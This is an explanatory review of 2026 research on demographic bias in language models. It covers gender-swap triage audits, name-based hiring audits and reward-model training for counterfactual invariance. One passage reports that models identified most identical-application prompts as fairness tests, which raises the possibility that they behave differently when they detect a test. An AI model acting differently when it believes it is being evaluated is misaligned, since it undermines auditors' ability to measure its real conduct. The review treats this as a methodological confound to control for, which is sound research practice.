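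The strongest evidence of bias comes from Young and Matthews's audit of emergency triage, *EQUITRIAGE* (2026). They asked five models to rate the urgency of cases from a Boston hospital on a scale from 1 (most urgent) to 5. Each prompt gave the patient's age, gender, complaint, vital signs and medication, plus an invented first name. For 9,346 cases, they made a second version with the opposite gender and a new name typical of the same race.

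They counted how often the rating changed (the flip rate) and in which direction. The ratio in the table is the number of changes in which the woman's version was rated less urgent than the man's, divided by the number in which it was rated more urgent. The last column gives the flip rate after they removed name, age and gender from both versions.

| Model | Flip rate | Ratio | Flip rate, details removed |
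|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 12.0% | 2.15 | 11.9% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 11.7% | 1.34 | 0.5% |
| GPT-4.1-Nano | 9.9% | 1.11 | 4.8% |
| Mistral-Small-3.2 | 12.7% | 0.92 | 13.5% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 43.8% | 0.92 | 63.5% |

Without these details, the two versions of a case should be identical, so the last column measures how often a model changes its answer to the same prompt. Young and Matthews checked this separately for Gemini, and 2 of 499 repeated prompts (0.4%) got a different rating, close to the 0.5% in the table. But they treat removing the details as a way to reduce bias that worked for some models and failed for others.

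On this reading, Nemotron's 43.8% flip rate is not evidence of gender bias, because the model is extremely unstable anyway. DeepSeek's flip rate is also no higher than its noise, but the direction of its changes is hard to explain by chance. The woman's version was less urgent in about 8.2% of pairs, and the man's in 3.8%. For chest pain, the woman's version was less urgent in 91 pairs and the man's in 10. With the details removed, the ratio between the two fell to 1.00, as expected from noise alone.

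Checking outcomes separately for each gender would not have revealed the effect of changing only the patient's gender. Among patients with the same DeepSeek urgency rating, the hospital had admitted men and women at rates that differed by at most 1.3 percentage points.

Telling the models to ignore demographics had little effect on DeepSeek, whose ratio stayed at 2.12. The flip rate rose to 34.3% for Mistral and 38.1% for GPT-4.1-Nano. Young and Matthews interpret this as increased sensitivity to gender, but nobody measured how stable these models are under the instruction.

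For DeepSeek, changing only the gender word and pronouns gave a ratio of 1.57, so these words alone account for part of the bias. Replacing only the name with another typical of the same gender and race, such as Keisha with Aaliyah, changed 9.9% of ratings, in no consistent direction.

The gender word alone changed 19.2% of Gemini's ratings and the name alone changed 18.5%, while the two together changed 11.7%. The gender word had a ratio of 1.00, and Young and Matthews conclude that Gemini's bias arises only when the two are combined.

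That result may also be an artefact of running the altered prompts on a different online service from the originals. The switch could have added random changes, which pull the ratio towards 1. The DeepSeek comparison used one service throughout, so it is more reliable.

### Later audits that found little

Two later audits found no clear demographic differences. Young and Matthews studied pain treatment by testing 24 configurations of 17 models on patients of four races and both sexes. They stated the patient's identity outright or signalled it with one of two names per group. None of 1,386 comparisons remained significant after correction, and every difference in rated pain was equivalent to zero within one point on a ten-point scale. The results for opioids were less precise, and the first part of the study couldn't rule out differences of about 20 percentage points. Results varied far more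 between models, which gave the same reference patient the high dose in anywhere from 6% to 93% of responses.

Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, sent 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and triage to five current models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. The applications differed only in the name, and none of the 36 planned comparisons remained statistically significant after correction. Being listed first helped a candidate about as much as any demographic difference they measured.

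A model might show no bias only because the prompt looks like a test. When Vohra and Ravikiran showed models identical applications under different names and asked what the request was for, 89% of the answers described it as a fairness or bias test. They then hid the comparison among applications of varying quality. Only 2% of the answers mentioned such a test, and there was still no detectable bias. For hiring, they could rule out a ranking penalty as large as one reported in an earlier study, but the lending and triage data were too noisy to rule out a penalty of that size.

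### Training a model to ignore the detail

Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, try to train the dependence away. Let H(r) stand for the conclusions, recommendations, assumptions, supporting information and tone of a response. They require

p(H(r) = h | t) ≈ p(H(r) = h | t′)

for every possible behaviour h. This allows the wording to differ, but it covers more than the final recommendation. A model that gives men and women the same advice but explains it more simply to women fails.

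Nobody can compute H for open-ended text, so they use a reward model, a network trained to score responses as human raters would. Its training data consists of pairs of responses to the same prompt, one of which the raters preferred. With R for the reward, r⁺ for the preferred response and r⁻ for the other, the training loss is the average of

−log σ(R(t,r⁺) − R(t,r⁻)),

where σ is the logistic function. Adding 5 to the reward of every response to one prompt leaves this loss unchanged. Rewards for different prompts therefore need not be on the same scale, and nothing in the training makes the model treat t and t′ alike.

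GRPO, a common reinforcement learning method, doesn't stop a language model from learning to respond differently to men and women. It samples a group of responses to one prompt, subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides by the standard deviation. The language model then learns to produce the responses that scored above average. Subtracting the average cancels a bonus given equally to every response to a man's prompt, but GRPO never compares those responses with the responses to a woman's prompt. If the reward model scores a warm tone higher for women and a direct list higher for men, the language model will learn both habits.

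Demir and colleagues tested Skywork, a widely used reward model, for such preferences by scoring identical responses under both prompts. On average, a response scored 0.24 higher under the white or male prompt, a difference that is harmless under GRPO. Responses also scored higher under the prompt that had produced them, by about 0.09 for race and 0.15 for gender. This second difference affects GRPO because it rewards tailoring the response to the group.

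They tested four ways of linking the two prompts during training:

- **Response matching** penalises differences between the model's next-word probabilities under the two prompts, given the same text so far. It also penalises harmless differences, such as pronouns.
- **Reward symmetrization** scores each response under both prompts and averages the two rewards. A simple rule, written τ, first swaps words such as "she" and "he" to fit the other prompt. A response with rewards of 10 and 2 still beats one with 5 and 5, so the training can favour a response that suits only one group.
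- Reward expectation matching penalises the squared difference between the average rewards for the two prompts. This difference may only reflect the reward model's inconsistent scale.
- **Transformed reward expectation matching** avoids the scale problem by comparing both sets of responses under the same prompt. It minimises

½(E[R(t,r)] − E[R(t,τ(r′))])² + ½(E[R(t′,r′)] − E[R(t′,τ(r))])²,

where E is the average over responses, and r and r′ are responses to t and t′. For example, the first term takes the advice given to men, rewrites it for a woman and checks whether it scores as well as the advice given to women.

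Even the last objective is much weaker than the definition. If a model gave women advice to save and men advice to invest, and the reward model scored both answers equally, the penalty would be zero.

### What the training achieved

Demir and colleagues started with a small model, Qwen3-4B, which they had fine-tuned on 10,000 conversations that didn't mention people. This fine-tuned model was fairly unbiased but unhelpful. Ordinary GRPO made it more helpful but more biased. The GRPO-trained model had the largest gap between groups on DiscrimEval, a set of yes-or-no decisions about people, and lower scores on all four measures of open-ended responses.

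All four alternatives became about as helpful as ordinary GRPO, and bias still grew under each of them, but more slowly. Transformed reward expectation matching had the best score for open-ended responses. Response matching did well on yes-or-no decisions but much worse on open-ended responses. When asked about the role of a male change management executive, the model trained with response matching described the job, but for a female executive it added gender inclusion to her duties and praised women's empathy.

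Three language models scored the open-ended responses, and agreement between them was only fair, with a weighted kappa of 0.26 on the prompts that should get the same response. Each judge also scored one response at a time and had to infer what the other group would have received. Different advice to two groups could therefore get full marks if each response was reasonable on its own. As a result, the evidence that the method reduces stereotyped remarks is better than the evidence that it makes responses the same across groups.

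### A name is not a clean change

A name suggests class, age, region and religion as well as gender or race. If a model responds differently to two names, any of these could be the reason. Yang and colleagues call swapping names a compound treatment because it changes several things at once.

Suppose a model suggests a salary $2,000 lower to anyone whose name sounds working-class, and race has no effect. If 70% of the names on an auditor's list of Black names and 30% on the list of White names sound working-class, the auditor will find an $800 gap and attribute it to race. Using more names from the same lists averages out the quirks of individual names but leaves this gap in place. Vohra and Ravikiran used 40 name pairs and acknowledge that they couldn't separate race from class.

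Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) provide the best evidence on this problem in *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, which compares different signals for the same group. They ran 14.8 million prompts asking for medical, salary and legal advice. They signalled the user's race through a first name, an explicit label, an earlier conversation or African American English, and measured how each signal changed the responses compared with no signal.

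Three separate lists of names produced almost the same shifts in responses, with a correlation of about 0.99. The correlation was 0.84 between shifts from names and shifts from explicit labels for the same group, and only 0.49 between shifts from dialect and those from the other signals. Responses mostly differed little between Black and White users when the signal was a name or earlier conversations, but often differed when it was a label or dialect. For legal advice from GPT-5.2, the direction of the difference also depended on the signal.

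The result is reproducible across name lists, but the names on all of them could carry the same associations with social class. Some of the disagreement between signals of identity may also be unrelated to identity, because translating a prompt into another dialect rewords all of it, while including a name adds only one line.

Name audits are still useful. If a hiring system rejects people called Keisha more often, those applicants lose out whether the cause is race or class. The audit measures how the system treats people with such names, but the result can't be attributed to race alone. Explicit race labels are more specific, but real users seldom state their race, and a model may respond more carefully when they do. To separate race from class, an auditor could choose names that vary in perceived class within each race, or state the person's education and occupation in every prompt. The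 same-group name swap in EQUITRIAGE is also a useful control because it shows how much a new name matters when gender and race stay the same.

The training method of Demir and colleagues mostly uses explicit words such as "female" and "black" instead of names. Its swapping rule τ leaves names unchanged, so if a response addresses the user by name, the swapped version still carries the original demographic signal.

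### When the response should differ

Some responses should depend on the demographic detail. Lower abdominal pain in a young woman could be an ectopic pregnancy, so a triage system that ignored sex would be dangerous. Yang and colleagues stress that their method measures whether a model is sensitive to an attribute, not whether it should be.

Audits usually leave out cases where the patient's sex is obviously medically relevant. EQUITRIAGE excluded obstetric visits and made no gender-swapped version of 22 further cases, such as prostate and ovarian complaints. Sex can still be relevant in the remaining cases, so some of the changed ratings may be medically justified. For abdominal pain, however, DeepSeek rated the woman's version less urgent than the man's 2.41 times as often as the reverse. A possible pregnancy can't explain this result, because it would make the woman's case more urgent.

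CAFFE applies the same similarity test to every pair, so a tester has to sort out the justified differences afterwards. Demir and colleagues instead label each of their 2,582 pairs in advance:

| Label | Pairs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Invariant: the responses should match | 1,737 | Cooking instructions for a black or white user |
| Dependent: the responses should differ | 379 | Notable female or male filmmakers |
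| Agnostic: either is acceptable | 466 | Advice before a blind date |

A pair is dependent if, for example, the demographic detail changes a health risk or makes one version of the question impossible. A second experiment used both invariant and dependent pairs for training but applied the new objectives only to the invariant ones. The judges' scores for responses to dependent pairs stayed near their starting level, whereas under ordinary GRPO those scores fell.

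The benchmark results were less favourable. Transformed reward expectation matching was less accurate than ordinary GRPO on multiple-choice questions where the groups should be treated differently, and both methods ended with the same gap on DiscrimEval. The model may have become slightly too reluctant to distinguish between groups where it should, without becoming fairer in yes-or-no decisions.

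The labels are open to dispute. A language model assigned them under a policy written with domain experts, and Demir and colleagues acknowledge that the choices are normative. For the test prompt "I'm a black person. How do I achieve a long term savings goal?", their policy calls for the same advice a white person would get. In one example, the model recommended Black-led organisations that offer savings programmes. Some users would find this patronising, but others may have mentioned their race because they wanted such suggestions. A name stored in an account's settings doesn't imply that wish, so the right response may depend on how the detail reached the model as well as on the question.
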